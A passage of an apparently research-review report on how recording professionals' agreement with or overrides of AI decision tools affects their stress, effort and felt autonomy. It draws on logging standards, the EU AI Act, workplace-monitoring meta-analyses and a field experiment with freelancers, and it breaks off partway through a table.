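# How recording agreement and disagreement with AI tools affects professionals' stress, effort and autonomy

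## What is recorded when a professional follows or overrides an AI tool

Many professionals now use software recommendations when they decide cases. A loan officer sees an estimate of default risk, a judge sees a score for a defendant, and a nurse sees a warning that a patient may be getting worse. In this report, an AI tool is any software that gives a prediction or recommendation for a case a person must decide, including simple statistical scores. The person makes the final decision, and the software usually stores what they did with the prediction or recommendation.

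A decision log stores the tool's recommendation, the professional's decision and any reason the professional gave. An override is a final decision that differs from the recommendation, and the agreement rate is the share of cases in which the two match. Anyone with access to the log can compute an agreement rate for each professional. Professionals who know this may feel more strain, take more care over each case, feel less free or become less willing to override the tool. Research on these effects comes from settings as different as cockpit simulators and criminal courts, and few studies measure more than one or two of the effects.

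Advice from a colleague rarely leaves a record of whether it was followed. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, a field experiment with freelance workers, Almog (2026) writes that nobody can easily establish after a meeting who relied on whose advice, whereas AI recommendations leave "a durable and auditable trace".

### A log entry, field by field

An invented entry for a loan decision might look like this.

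| Field | Entry | What a reader can work out from it |
|---|---|---|
| Case | Application 4471, small-business loan | Which file to open, and later whether the borrower repaid |
| First judgment | Approve, 10:41 | What the officer thought before seeing the advice |
| Recommendation | Refuse, default risk 31% | What the tool advised |
| Time shown | 10:42 | When the advice could begin to influence the officer |
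| Final decision | Approve, 10:46 | An override, after four minutes with the advice in view |
| Reason code | "Information not in the model"; comment: "new supply contract, signed" | How the officer justified the departure |
| Decided by | Officer 118 | Whose agreement rate the case counts towards |
| Reviewer | Branch manager, monthly sample | Who checked the decision |

Real logs are less complete. In health care, *CDS Hooks*, a specification from the medical-data standards body HL7, defines the feedback that a hospital's record system can send to a decision-support service. Each message must include an identifier for the advice, an outcome of "accepted" or "overridden", and a time. An override can also include a reason code and a free-text comment, but an acceptance has no field for a reason. A hospital may let clinicians override advice without giving a reason, but if it collects reasons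 through this format, it collects them only from those who disagree.

Advice that a clinician ignores produces no feedback message, partly because the clinician may still act on it later. An agreement rate based only on these messages therefore leaves out ignored advice. If a service issues 100 pieces of advice and clinicians accept 40, override 10 and ignore 50, the messages give an agreement rate of 80%, although clinicians accepted 40% of all the advice.

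The HL7 feedback message has no field for the clinician's name, although one of the specification's sample requests for advice includes a user identifier. US certification rules for health-record software have been more explicit. *Decision support interventions* (2025), from ONC, the federal office that runs the certification programme, lists the minimum contents of an exportable feedback record: the intervention, the action taken, any feedback from the user, the user, the date and the location. This list may have changed since, because in October 2026 ONC issued a deregulatory final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), which removes and revises parts of the certification programme and covers decision support among other subjects.

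In some designs, professionals are asked to give reasons for agreeing with the tool as well as for overriding it. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) gives a sample record in which a reviewer corrects a tool's diagnosis of an equipment fault. The tool at first favours a faulty sensor, with a score of 0.91 against 0.84 for a faulty linkage. The reviewer rejects one argument because it does not apply to that serial number, and adds evidence that a new sensor had not fixed the fault. The sensor's score falls to −1.02, and the reviewer authorises the linkage diagnosis. The record includes the reviewer's identity and a written reason for each of the three steps, including the approval.

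The professional's first judgment is the most useful field for a researcher, but the HL7 and ONC lists both lack it. Without it, nobody can tell whether a person agreed with the tool all along or switched to its answer. For example, two people might each match the tool in 95 of 100 cases. If one reached the same answer independently in all 95, while the other did so in 70 and switched in 25, their agreement rates are identical, but the tool changed none of the first person's decisions and a quarter of the second's. Almog therefore had workers answer before they saw the recommendation, and defined reliance as how often they changed their answer to match it.

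No common format records every item in the loan table. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) surveyed more than 25 ways of logging automated decisions and found none that combined the context and logic of a decision with override records and timing. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) describes a fuller schema with six groups of data, one of them reserved for human overrides. It considers a record good if an outsider could use it to reconstruct the decision and its circumstances.

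### Who reads the log, and why

Organisations keep these records for several purposes, which require different data. HL7's stated reason for collecting feedback is to improve the service. If clinicians keep dismissing a warning, the supplier should learn of it. Neither this use nor much management reporting requires names. For example, a manual for the hospital-software vendor CPSI's *DSI Dashboard and Feedback Report* (2024) describes a screen of statistics on prompts that the system triggered and clinicians acknowledged or commented on. Users can filter the statistics by organisation, period or type of prompt.

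An audit usually needs more information, because the auditor wants to know who approved what. A legal defence needs even more, and the record can help or hurt the professional. A doctor who overrode a correct warning will have to explain why, and a doctor who followed a wrong one may have to show that they looked at the patient. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a record can satisfy a duty to keep logs and still fail to show that anyone was in a position to oversee the decision, if a reader cannot tell from it what the events meant and how they were related.

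Records of agreement and disagreement are most likely to affect behaviour when they are used to appraise professionals. Almog imagines a hiring committee whose members can see that one colleague nearly always follows the algorithm, a hospital where supervisors notice that a radiologist rarely departs from the AI, and a court where a judge's low override rate is visible to peers. An evaluator is anyone who uses the record to judge the professional, whether a manager, a client, a court president or a voter. If a log contains names, an evaluator can later use it without any change to its fields, even if the organisation set it up to improve a model. Professionals have to guess whether this will happen, and their guess may matter more than the log's official purpose.

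### What the knowledge of being recorded can change

A decision log becomes a form of electronic performance monitoring once an employer uses it to track individual employees. Electronic performance monitoring is the use of technology to observe, record and analyse how employees do their work. Such monitoring is much older than AI tools, and meta-analyses have pooled its effects on performance and stress. Reactivity is a change in people's behaviour caused by knowing that it is being observed or measured. This change can improve or worsen their work. For example, a nurse might read the chart twice because the log will show her decision, or she might accept a doubtful alert to avoid giving a reason for overriding it.

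Stress is the strain people feel when the demands on them seem to exceed their ability to cope. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire and sometimes through bodily signs such as heart rate. Effort is a separate outcome, usually estimated from time spent. Almog, for example, uses the seconds that workers spent on their first answer. A slower decision is weak evidence of stress, since people also slow down when a problem interests them.

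Felt autonomy is a person's sense that their actions at work are their own choice. Discretion is both the authority to decide a case on one's own judgment within the rules and the use of that authority. An organisation can take away the authority, for instance by requiring a supervisor's signature for every override. It can also leave the authority in place while people stop using it, because each override requires an explanation, earns them a bad mark or makes a colleague suspicious. Both cases appear in the log as a fall in overrides. To distinguish them, a researcher has to read the rules, ask the staff, or compare people who have the same powers but whose decisions are seen by different people. A target such as the one that held insurance case managers to within 1 percent of an algorithm's forecast falls between the two cases, since it can leave the formal power in place but penalise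 people for using it.

*Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy* (Grosser, 2026) applies a model by Schulz and Harrison that divides physicians' autonomy into seven components. These include control over diagnosis and treatment and control over the evaluation of care. Using AI to audit doctors after the fact falls under evaluation. A hospital could therefore leave every treatment decision to its doctors and still reduce their autonomy by changing how it judges those decisions. The study pretested an interview guide with seven German hospital physicians who had used an AI tool for choosing antibiotics. Most did not expect to lose clinical autonomy, but a few would question their own competence if the AI disagreed with them. The sample is too small to show how common either view is, and the themes concern AI advice in general more than the recording of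 overrides.

Image concerns are worries about how a choice makes one's skill, effort or confidence look to others. Following the tool may look lazy, and overriding it may look arrogant. Accountability differs from image concerns because it involves an actual demand to answer for one's work. Under process accountability, people have to justify how they reached a decision, as when a bank asks the officer in the loan example to defend the reasoning about the supply contract. Under outcome accountability, others judge them on how the decision turned out, which in this example means whether the borrower repays. Ranking officers by agreement rate applies neither kind of accountability, because the rate doesn't show their reasons or the results.

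### Why a high agreement rate can reward the worse decision-maker

Suppose a tool gives yes-or-no recommendations in 200 cases and is right in 170 of them, or 85%. Two people each decide all 200 cases with the tool's recommendations in front of them. Because there are only two possible answers, an override is correct exactly when the tool is wrong.

| | Person A | Person B |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 10 | 30 |
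| Correct overrides | 2 | 18 |
| Wrong overrides | 8 | 12 |
| Final decisions right | 170 + 2 − 8 = 164 (82%) | 170 + 18 − 12 = 176 (88%) |
| Agreement rate | 95% | 85% |

Person A does worse than the tool would have done alone, and Person B does better. A manager who rewards agreement rewards A.

The number of correct final decisions equals the number the tool got right, plus correct overrides, minus wrong ones. Overriding therefore helps whenever a person is right in more than half of their overrides, provided the cases are yes-or-no and all errors are equally serious. A is right in 20% of them and B in 60%. The number of overrides alone is a very poor guide to accuracy. Someone with B's agreement rate of 85% could get anywhere from 140 to 200 decisions right, depending on which 30 cases they overrode. They would get all 200 right if they overrode only the tool's 30 errors.

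Pressure to agree with the tool could help A and harm B. If A stopped overriding altogether, A's accuracy would rise from 82% to 85%. If B cut back to 10 overrides of the same average quality, six right and four wrong, B would make 172 correct decisions instead of 176. A manager can tell A from B only by learning which decisions were right, and in many jobs that information comes late or never. The agreement rate is available the same day, which partly explains its appeal.

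### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's 2024 AI Act requires logging and human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 12* requires these systems to allow automatic recording of events over their lifetime, so that people can identify risks, track the system after its sale and monitor its operation. Under *Article 14*, the people overseeing a system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular situation. The system must also be designed to help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

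The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the duties of organisations that use high-risk AI systems. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must normally keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. Before using a high-risk system at the workplace, employers must tell workers' representatives and the affected workers that workers will be subject to it. The paragraph on this duty does not mention agreement rates or who may look at them.

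None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law of July 2026, sets a start date of 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, credit scoring and the courts. For AI in products regulated under Annex I, such as medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then are generally covered only if their design changes significantly, but providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

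The EU AI Act does not require a named override log for every AI system. Its requirement to identify the people who verify results covers remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a software team whose logs identified the customer organisation but not the individual user. The team thought that identifying users might conflict with data privacy. People who want proof of oversight, however, push for more detailed records. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and errors are insufficient for high-risk work, and proposes recording the points at which a human exercised oversight and who owned the final decision. These records would provide better evidence of human judgment, but they would also mean observing professionals more closely, which could affect their readiness to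 use the power to override that Article 14 protects.

### How people might respond

Professionals who know that the log will show each agreement and override could follow the tool more often. If only overrides need a reason, agreeing takes less effort in a doubtful case, and an error made by following the tool may be easier to excuse than one made by overriding it. They could also follow the tool less often if the evaluator is likely to see frequent agreement as a sign of weak judgment. The effect probably depends on who the evaluator is and what they admire.

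Professionals may read a file more carefully to defend a decision, and may then override the AI tool more often, less often or as often as before. The extra effort raises accuracy only if the file contains something they had missed, so longer decision times in a study do not show that decisions improved.

People may also change the kind of mistake they make while their rate of agreement with the tool hardly changes. A bank can trace a default to the loan officer who approved the loan, but it can't tell whether an applicant the officer refused would have repaid. An officer under scrutiny can therefore reduce the visible errors by refusing more of the doubtful applicants. The bank's default figures will improve while good borrowers go elsewhere.

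## What research on electronic monitoring at work found about performance, stress and autonomy

Researchers have studied electronic performance monitoring, such as counting keystrokes and timing phone calls, since the 1980s. Their work is the largest body of evidence on how people respond when they know that software records what they do. The two meta-analyses described here, which each combine the results of many studies, found no overall improvement in performance and somewhat more stress among monitored people.

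### Two meta-analyses

*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) pooled 73 independent samples covering 17,512 people. The researchers searched research databases, dissertations and the programmes of three academic conferences. Two of them coded each sample, and the group settled disagreements by discussion. One analysis compared monitored people with unmonitored ones, and another compared people under different kinds of monitoring.

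In a later version covering 94 samples and 23,461 people, Ravid and colleagues found no evidence that workers performed better when monitored. Monitored workers were more stressed, whatever form the monitoring took. Workers had better attitudes where the monitoring was transparent and less invasive.

Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction*, started from 9,617 database records and ended with 63 studies containing 70 independent samples. They registered their hypotheses about satisfaction, stress and performance in advance. They later added counterproductive behaviour, which includes deliberately slow work and wasting the employer's resources, at a reviewer's suggestion.

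Both teams reported their results as correlations, which run from −1 to 1. A positive figure in the table means the outcome was higher under monitoring. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. If a range includes zero, the result is consistent with there being no relationship.

| Outcome | Ravid and colleagues, 2020 version | Siegel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | .05 (−.01 to .12), 37 samples | −.01 (−.06 to .03), 32 samples |
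| Stress | .19 (.15 to .23), 21 samples | .11 (.05 to .17), 34 samples |
| Job satisfaction | −.02 (−.12 to .08), 11 samples | −.10 (−.16 to −.04), 16 samples |
| Felt autonomy | −.12 (−.33 to .10), 3 samples | No estimate |
| Sense of invaded privacy | .34 (.04 to .64), 4 samples | No estimate |
| Counterproductive behaviour | No estimate | .09 (.02 to .16), 11 samples |

The 2020 version also reported a small gain of .11 in task performance (how well people do a job's core duties). This earlier figure deserves little weight because the larger version found no evidence that monitoring helps.

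A correlation of .11 between monitoring and stress is small. Suppose an employer monitors half its staff, and stress scores follow a bell curve in both halves. Monitored staff would then score about 0.22 standard deviations higher on average than unmonitored staff. In a random pair with one person from each half, the monitored person would be the more stressed about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if monitoring made no difference. With the higher estimate of .19, the figure would be about 61%. That estimate is higher partly because Ravid and colleagues corrected for imprecise questionnaires; before the correction it was .17.

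Siegel and colleagues argue that even a small effect could matter to people who are monitored at work for hours a day over many years. This is plausible, but the pooled figures cannot show whether the strain builds up or people get used to being watched. Ravid and colleagues list that question among those for future research.

### Where the stress finding comes from

The stress result looks less secure when laboratory and field studies are considered separately. Siegel and colleagues found a correlation between monitoring and stress of .16 in 21 field samples and .00 in 13 laboratory samples. Nearly all the laboratory studies were experiments, in which researchers decided who was monitored. All but three of the field studies compared existing groups or asked employees how much they were monitored. The clearest evidence of stress therefore comes from the field studies, which are less able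 to show whether monitoring caused it.

Siegel and colleagues think laboratory studies probably underestimate the effect, with good reason. In one experiment undergraduates put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes, and in another they folded paper aeroplanes. Nobody's salary or career depended on the result. The laboratory samples were also small, with 651 people in total, compared with 7,543 in the field studies.

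But field studies can fail to separate the effects of monitoring from those of the job. Simple, repetitive work is the easiest to monitor, and it may be stressful even without monitoring. *Monitoring what and how* (2015) cites evidence that some organisations simplified tasks so they could use monitoring technology, which left workers with less discretion. An employee in such a job might report more stress because the work has become dull and fast, even if the recording barely bothers them. A hospital or bank that adds a decision log without changing the job might see a smaller effect than the field figure suggests.

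### What purpose, invasiveness and transparency change

Ravid and colleagues sorted the monitoring in each study by what employers had told workers about its purpose. In the 2020 version, the correlation with stress was .15 for monitoring to appraise performance or prevent losses, and .19 for monitoring without a stated purpose. The correlation for administrative and safety monitoring was .16, but it came from only four samples and its interval, −.04 to .37, included zero. Ravid and colleagues still wrote that stress was significantly higher for every purpose they could test.

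None of the studies of monitoring for training and development measured stress. The evidence on stress is therefore thin for two likely uses of a decision log, training and legal record-keeping, and stronger for appraisal.

The correlation between monitoring and task performance varied with the purpose of the monitoring. It was .20 for administrative and safety monitoring, .08 for appraisal and −.05 where employers gave no reason, though the last figure was not reliably different from zero. The timing of data collection made little difference to stress. The correlation between monitoring and stress was .18 when software collected data continuously and .21 when it collected data periodically or stored it for later viewing, as a decision log usually does.

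In this scheme, monitoring is more invasive if it collects more kinds of information, identifies individuals, or gives workers less control over how and when it happens. A decision log becomes more invasive if it names people and they have no say in who reads it. More invasive monitoring was correlated with lower felt autonomy (−.22, across five samples and 1,502 people). This is better evidence about autonomy than the three samples that compared monitored with unmonitored people. It was also correlated with worse performance (−.22), although the interval of −.42 to −.01 only just excludes zero.

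Transparency here means how much workers know about the monitoring, including its purpose and the data it collects. It had a correlation of .38 with job satisfaction and .22 with a sense of fairness, so employers who explain a decision log can expect a better reception. It is less clear whether an explanation also lowers stress, because Ravid and colleagues found only two samples that tested this, too few for an estimate. Kalischko and Riedl (2021), in *Electronic Performance Monitoring in the Digital Workplace*, list five studies in which fully announcing the monitoring reduced its effect on stress. The list suggests that announcements help, but they did not pool the effect sizes, so it can't show by how much. This evidence suggests that the EU AI Act's duty to tell workers about high-risk systems is more likely to improve their attitudes than to reduce their stress.

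Feedback and performance targets appear to make monitoring worse for workers, but the evidence is weak. Siegel and colleagues found that monitoring had a correlation with stress of .27 where the system gave people feedback and −.02 where it did not. However, all 11 samples without feedback came from laboratories, while three of the four with feedback came from the field, so the difference could be due to the setting. Monitoring's correlation with job satisfaction was −.25 with targets and −.08 without them, but only two samples had targets. Targets made no clear difference to stress.

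### Why monitoring might cause stress

Siegel and colleagues use Karasek's 1979 model, which attributes strain to high demands combined with little control. Demands heighten people's arousal. If people can choose how to work, they can use that energy to meet the demands, for example by reordering tasks or spending longer on a hard case. Otherwise they stay tense, and the tension becomes harmful over time. Monitoring could raise demands by drawing attention to measured performance, and reduce control by making people feel that they must work in a particular way.

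*The hazards of performance management* (Miraglia and colleagues, 2024) used two waves of a French working conditions survey with 17,081 respondents. Monitoring and goal setting were associated with more intense work, which was in turn associated with more sick leave and more working while ill. Performance evaluation had a weak association in the opposite direction. The survey covered performance management in general, so it doesn't isolate electronic recording, and sickness is a rather indirect measure of stress.

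The claim about control has less support, because the 2020 estimate of the relationship between monitoring and how much autonomy workers feel they have was uncertain. A doctor who must type a reason for each override of an AI tool loses only a few seconds if nobody reads the reasons. But if a manager questions every override, the doctor may come to feel that accepting the tool's recommendation is the only safe choice.

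Self-determination theory, a psychological account of motivation, distinguishes autonomous motivation, where people act out of interest or because the task fits their own goals, from controlled motivation, where they act for rewards or under pressure from others (Hagger and Starr, 2026). A loan officer may check an applicant's accounts because it is important to get the decision right. After the bank starts recording overrides, the officer may make the same check to have something to show the branch manager, and so feel less autonomous.

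On this account, people who work mainly to satisfy an evaluator may stop making an effort where the evaluator can't see it. Siegel and colleagues cite a 2002 experiment by Stanton and Julian in which people concentrated on the monitored parts of their work and neglected the rest. A log that records agreement and speed, but not how carefully someone examined the file, could therefore lead people to examine files less carefully. However, when Ravid and colleagues pooled seven samples, they found slightly higher motivation and engagement under monitoring (.09), though most of those studies involved continuous monitoring to appraise performance and may not represent other kinds.

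### Why monitoring might fail to raise effort

Economists usually start from agency theory, which predicts that monitoring raises effort. An employer can't specify every detail of a job, so employees have some freedom to do less than the employer wants. Monitoring gives the employer better information and makes slacking riskier. *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes a field experiment at a telemarketing company that supports this for some workers. The company changed how many bad calls it reported back to employees, so that monitoring seemed lighter than it was. Cheating increased overall, but a substantial number of employees did not cheat more when they had the chance, so more monitoring would have prevented little cheating among them.

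Monitoring might even make some people perform worse, if they take it as a sign of distrust. *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006) tested a related idea in an experiment where one player chose how many points to give another, who received double that amount. The recipient could first set a minimum or leave the choice free. When the minimum was low or moderate, people gave less on average than when there was none, and many saw the minimum as a sign of distrust. Some people who would have given generously gave little more than they had to.

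The minimum in this game restricted what people could choose, so it is closer to a rule that limits overrides than to a log that records decisions without consequences. *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring*, another field experiment, is closer to ordinary monitoring. The researchers hired students to identify euro coins and monitored only the quality of their work. Quality improved only when the penalties for mistakes were harsh, but punctuality got substantially worse whatever the penalties. About 10% of the students stole, and monitoring did not change this. Any gain in quality therefore came with more late arrivals, which a report on coin errors alone would not have shown.

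A different explanation is that monitoring weakens people's sense of responsibility. According to EQ Consultants' *Monitoring employees makes them more likely to break rules*, Thiel and colleagues surveyed more than 100 US employees and found that those who were monitored reported more unapproved breaks, theft of office equipment and deliberately slow work. This could mean that employers monitor workplaces with more misconduct, so the researchers then ran an experiment. They gave 200 US employees a series of tasks, told half of them that they were under electronic surveillance, and gave everyone an opportunity to cheat. Those told they were monitored were more likely to cheat. According to Fortune (2022), the researchers concluded that monitored people shift responsibility for their actions onto whoever oversees the monitoring.

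The telemarketing study made a different comparison, which may explain why its result seems to contradict this one. All the telemarketers were monitored, and their apparent chance of getting caught changed. Thiel and colleagues compared people under surveillance with people who were not. The findings could both be true if introducing monitoring weakens people's own standards while a higher risk of detection deters those who would cheat.

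A loss of responsibility would be particularly harmful in work with an AI tool, because following the tool may feel like obeying an instruction if the employer seems to want agreement. This is an inference from Thiel and colleagues' result, since they measured cheating and did not study advice.

### When software does the monitoring

Schlund and Zitek (2024), in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, asked whether people react differently to being monitored and judged by AI than by a person. They suspected that people expect an algorithm to miss the context of their actions, and so feel they must behave in ways it can't misread. In the first study, 107 Americans recalled one experience of each kind of monitoring and rated their autonomy on a scale from 1 to 7. The ratings averaged 2.81 under AI and 3.32 under a person.

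In the next two experiments, students on a video call thought up ideas for a theme park while either a research assistant or an "AI Technology Feed" monitored them. The feed was an ordinary account that the researchers had created. After three minutes, every group received a message that it was producing too few ideas, and the students later worked alone on a similar task. In the first experiment, with 157 students, those monitored by the supposed AI produced an average of 6.07 ideas in the individual task, compared with 8.37 for those monitored by a person. About 31% of the AI group criticised the monitoring, compared with about 7% of the other group.

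In that experiment, the human assistant had left the call between visits and spoken the message aloud, while the AI feed had stayed throughout and sent text. Schlund and Zitek therefore repeated the experiment with 117 people and made the two conditions nearly identical. The AI group again produced fewer ideas, an average of 6.18 against 7.74, and rated their autonomy lower, at 3.91 against 4.61. Lower autonomy statistically accounted for the extra criticism but not for the fall in output, which the experiment does not explain.

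The purpose of the monitoring changed the result. In the last study, 814 people imagined selling by telephone while either a person or an algorithm analysed a sample of their calls.

| Purpose of the analysis | Felt autonomy, algorithm | Felt autonomy, person |
|---|---|---|
| To evaluate the worker | 2.49 | 2.85 |
| To give feedback for the worker's development | 3.18 | 3.03 |

When the purpose was development, autonomy was slightly higher under an algorithm than under a person, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Under an algorithm, changing the purpose from evaluation to development raised autonomy by 0.69 points. This was about twice the 0.36-point difference between a person and an algorithm when the purpose was evaluation. However, participants were imagining a job, and an employee who had known the company for years might not believe that it would use the data only for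 feedback.

Schlund and Zitek did not include a group without surveillance, so their results show that AI surveillance was worse than human surveillance in these tasks, but not how much harm either does. They also did not measure stress. A person usually evaluates the decisions in a log, but a manager who ranks staff by how often they agree with the tool makes its recommendations the standard for their work. Professionals might then feel much as the students did, particularly if they think the tool lacks information about the case.

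Nadine Ostern, Jason Thatcher and their colleagues studied how people responded to this kind of authority in a real setting, Wikipedia (*MIS Quarterly*, January 2026; summarised in Leeds School of Business' *The rise of the bot boss*). In 2010 Wikipedia introduced ClueBot, a program that automatically removed edits it identified as vandalism. It caught about 70% of vandalism at the time. The researchers analysed weeks of public debate among editors, developers and Wikipedia's leaders. Editors objected to a program that could overrule them. In response, developers refined its rules and limited its authority, and Wikipedia created a formal way to challenge its decisions.

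The editors could argue with the people who controlled the bot, and error rates fell over time. Written reasons for overriding an AI tool could have a similar effect if the supplier reads them and changes the tool. But the study did not measure stress or effort, and its subjects were volunteers, who can leave more easily than a salaried nurse or judge. The bot's decision on an edit also stood until someone challenged it, which is not true of a tool that only advises.

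### How an average near zero can hide gains

The correlation between monitoring and performance averages −.01, but it varies between settings. Siegel and colleagues estimated that the true correlations have a standard deviation of .10 across studies. If they follow a bell curve, monitoring is associated with better performance in about 46% of settings and worse performance in the rest, and the correlation is above .10 in roughly one setting in seven. Ravid and colleagues found a wider spread, with 80% of the true correlations between −.18 and .28.

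Monitoring seems to improve performance in some call centres. In *The Invisible Eye?* (2014), Bhave followed employees' performance over time and found better call quality when assessments were closer together. This was not an experiment, so something else that came with frequent assessments, such as coaching, might explain part of the relationship. An earlier meta-analysis by Carroll (2006), which focused on monitoring with feedback, found a positive relationship with performance, but Siegel and colleagues' estimate for such monitoring was only .05 and could be zero.

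Kalischko and Riedl's count is similarly mixed, with performance improving in nine studies, getting worse in four and not changing in seven. They also list seven studies in which monitoring had a less favourable effect on performance when the task was difficult. This is a concern for professional work, because monitoring may help people keep up their pace on a task they already know how to do, but worry about the record could distract a judge or doctor who needs to think through a doubtful case.

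### How far the findings apply to professionals

Most of the studies in Siegel and colleagues' meta-analysis took place in laboratories or call centres. The participants' average age was about 29, and many were undergraduates or clerical workers. Half of the studies date from 2009 or earlier, when few workplaces had tools like today's AI. Siegel and colleagues note the lack of participants from professional backgrounds, and suggest that monitoring might have other effects in work such as health care, where other people depend on the employee.

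Exceptions include studies of police officers with body cameras and of public managers. Gosnell, List and Metcalfe (2020) ran a field experiment with airline captains, whose job requires a great deal of judgment. Siegel and colleagues report that the captains saved fuel especially when they had a specific limit to meet. This suggests that professionals can respond to monitoring combined with targets, at least when the goal is as easy to measure as fuel use.

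The evidence on performance also came mostly from laboratories (24 of 32 samples), while the evidence on stress came mostly from field studies (21 of 34). The conclusion that monitoring raises stress without improving performance therefore combines results from mostly different people and tasks. Few of the studies could show whether the same person became more stressed and worked no better.

Neither meta-analysis includes agreement with a tool's recommendation among its outcomes. Siegel and colleagues describe performance measures such as typing speed, corrected entries and ratings of call-centre staff. For most of these, the employer knows what good work looks like. Fewer typing errors mean better work, but a radiologist who overrides an AI tool less often may have become more accurate or merely more cautious. The monitoring studies can support a prediction that named decision logs will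 cause some extra stress, and that staff will mind them less if the employer explains them, but they are not direct evidence on whether overrides will become rarer.

Studies of electronic monitoring also mostly compare monitoring with no monitoring, without asking people to defend their reasoning. In some experiments on accountability, people put in more effort when they expected to justify a decision, so a log that leads to a serious conversation about a case may affect people differently from one that produces a score. The workplace alone does not determine whether the monitoring findings apply to a job. Nurses who advise patients by telephone, for example, may work in a monitored call centre and still make clinical judgments.

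The effects of monitoring may depend largely on who sees the data. Alavi, Weiss and colleagues studied management information systems and employees' daily performance (summarised in *Information Systems Research*'s *Research Spotlights*, March 2026). They recommend helping employees to understand and use their own performance data, but are more cautious about showing it to the rest of a team, which can make people feel watched and harm their performance. A professional's rate of agreement with an AI tool might therefore be useful feedback if only they can see it, but displaying it on a shared screen gives them reason to worry about what colleagues will think.

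## Freelancers whose use of AI advice was shown to an evaluator

In a field experiment in July 2025, Almog hired 450 people through the freelancing website Upwork to identify blurred photographs with help from an AI tool. Unlike in most monitoring studies, software recorded everyone's choices, and the groups differed only in how much of the record an evaluator could see. Workers who knew that an evaluator would see how often they took the tool's advice took it less often and made more mistakes. Almog measured their choices, accuracy and time, but not their stress or sense of autonomy.

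### The job and the three groups

Almog advertised a half-hour job for $10 under the name of a registered employer, BuildingAI. Applicants had to live in the United States and have experience with similar work, such as labelling data. Most were established on the site, where 81% had already earned more than $100. One person later withdrew their data, leaving 449 participants.

For each of 50 images, workers chose one of 16 categories, such as bear, clock or oven, and the tool then gave its own answer. If the two answers differed, workers could keep their own or switch to the tool's, but could not choose a third, which gave them a reason to take their first answer seriously. The instructions correctly stated that the tool was right 85% of the time, and warned that it might get some images wrong that people find easy.

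The company promised to invite 30% of the workers back for a similar job at $20. To help it choose, a human resources (HR) specialist would give each anonymous profile a score from 0 to 100. Almog divided the workers at random into three groups and told each group what the specialist would see.

| Group | What the HR specialist would see |
|---|---|
| Private (150 workers) | The worker's share of correct final answers |
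| Public (150 workers) | The same, plus how often the worker changed an answer after seeing the AI recommendation |
| Public with reassurance (149 workers) | The same as the public group; the specialist had also heard that all candidates had passed a screening and had good records on Upwork |

All three groups read that the specialist would judge who was likely to be most accurate in another session of the same task with the same tool. The number of second jobs was fixed so that workers would not fear that using the AI might show the company it needed fewer people.

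Workers had a small amount of real money at stake. The chance of a second job rose from 22% for the lowest-scoring tenth of workers to 40% for the highest, a difference of $3.60 in expected pay on a $20 job. Workers did not know this formula, but they could reasonably assume that a higher score would help.

### What changed when reliance was visible

The two public groups behaved almost identically, so Almog combined them for the main analysis.

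| Outcome | Private | Public groups |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the tool's answer, all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched, only images where the tool disagreed | 64.0% | 56.0% |
| First answer correct | 55.3% | 56.1% |
| Final answer correct | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| Seconds spent on first answer | 21.3 | 23.4 |
| Seconds spent deciding whether to switch | 10.1 | 9.4 |

The falls in switching and in final accuracy are very unlikely to be due to chance. Overrides, where a freelancer kept their first answer after the tool disagreed, rose from 36% to 44% of disagreements. They rose from about 17% to about 21% of all images, so the agreement rate fell from roughly 83% to 79%.

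The evidence on effort is weaker. Workers in the public groups spent about 10% longer on their first answers, or nearly two minutes over the whole job, but a difference this large could arise by chance about one time in 18. The extra time did not make their first answers reliably more accurate. Almog chose a task in which effort makes little difference, since looking at a blurred photograph for longer rarely makes it clearer. A loan officer who spends longer on a file may well find something useful, so this result is a poor guide to whether extra care helps in professional work.

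Workers in the public groups switched less often, but they do not appear to have become better at choosing which advice to reject. When they switched, they were right about as often as workers in the private group, and when they kept their own answers, they were right less often. Almog also ran a simulation that cancelled 14% of the private group's switches at random. This reduced the average gain from having the tool from 23.8 percentage points to 20.4, close to the public groups' actual gain of 20.3. The public groups' extra overrides therefore did about as much harm as random ones.

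Even the private group used the tool too little. No worker was more accurate alone than the tool, and anyone who always accepted its answer could have expected about 85% accuracy. With the tool's help, 24.7% of workers in the private group beat that figure, compared with 18.5% in the public groups. Visibility therefore made the underuse worse. With a weaker tool or more expert workers, the same reluctance to switch answers might have done no harm.

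The effect lasted through all 50 images. Almog found no sign that it depended on gender, ethnicity, education or experience on Upwork. The result for experience matters because newcomers, who have more to prove, might have accounted for the whole effect.

### Why a worker might turn down useful advice

In Almog's model, a worker who has given a first answer has a private confidence, *p*, that it is right. The tool's answer is right with probability κ, which was 0.85 in the experiment. A worker who cares only about accuracy should switch to the tool's answer whenever *p* is at or below κ.

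If the evaluator also sees how often the worker switches, each switch affects the evaluator's score in two ways. It changes the worker's expected accuracy by κ − *p* and adds to the worker's visible reliance. Let λ be the gain in accuracy needed to offset the harm that one more visible switch does to the score. The worker should now switch only if κ − *p* is at least λ, or equivalently if *p* is at most κ − λ.

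If λ is 0.36, close to the penalty workers later applied when they rated one another, the threshold falls from 85% confidence to 49%. The table applies this threshold to five invented images on which a worker and the tool disagree.

| Worker's confidence in own answer | Change in chance of being right after switching | Reliance private | Reliance visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +65 points | Switch | Switch |
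| 40% | +45 points | Switch | Switch |
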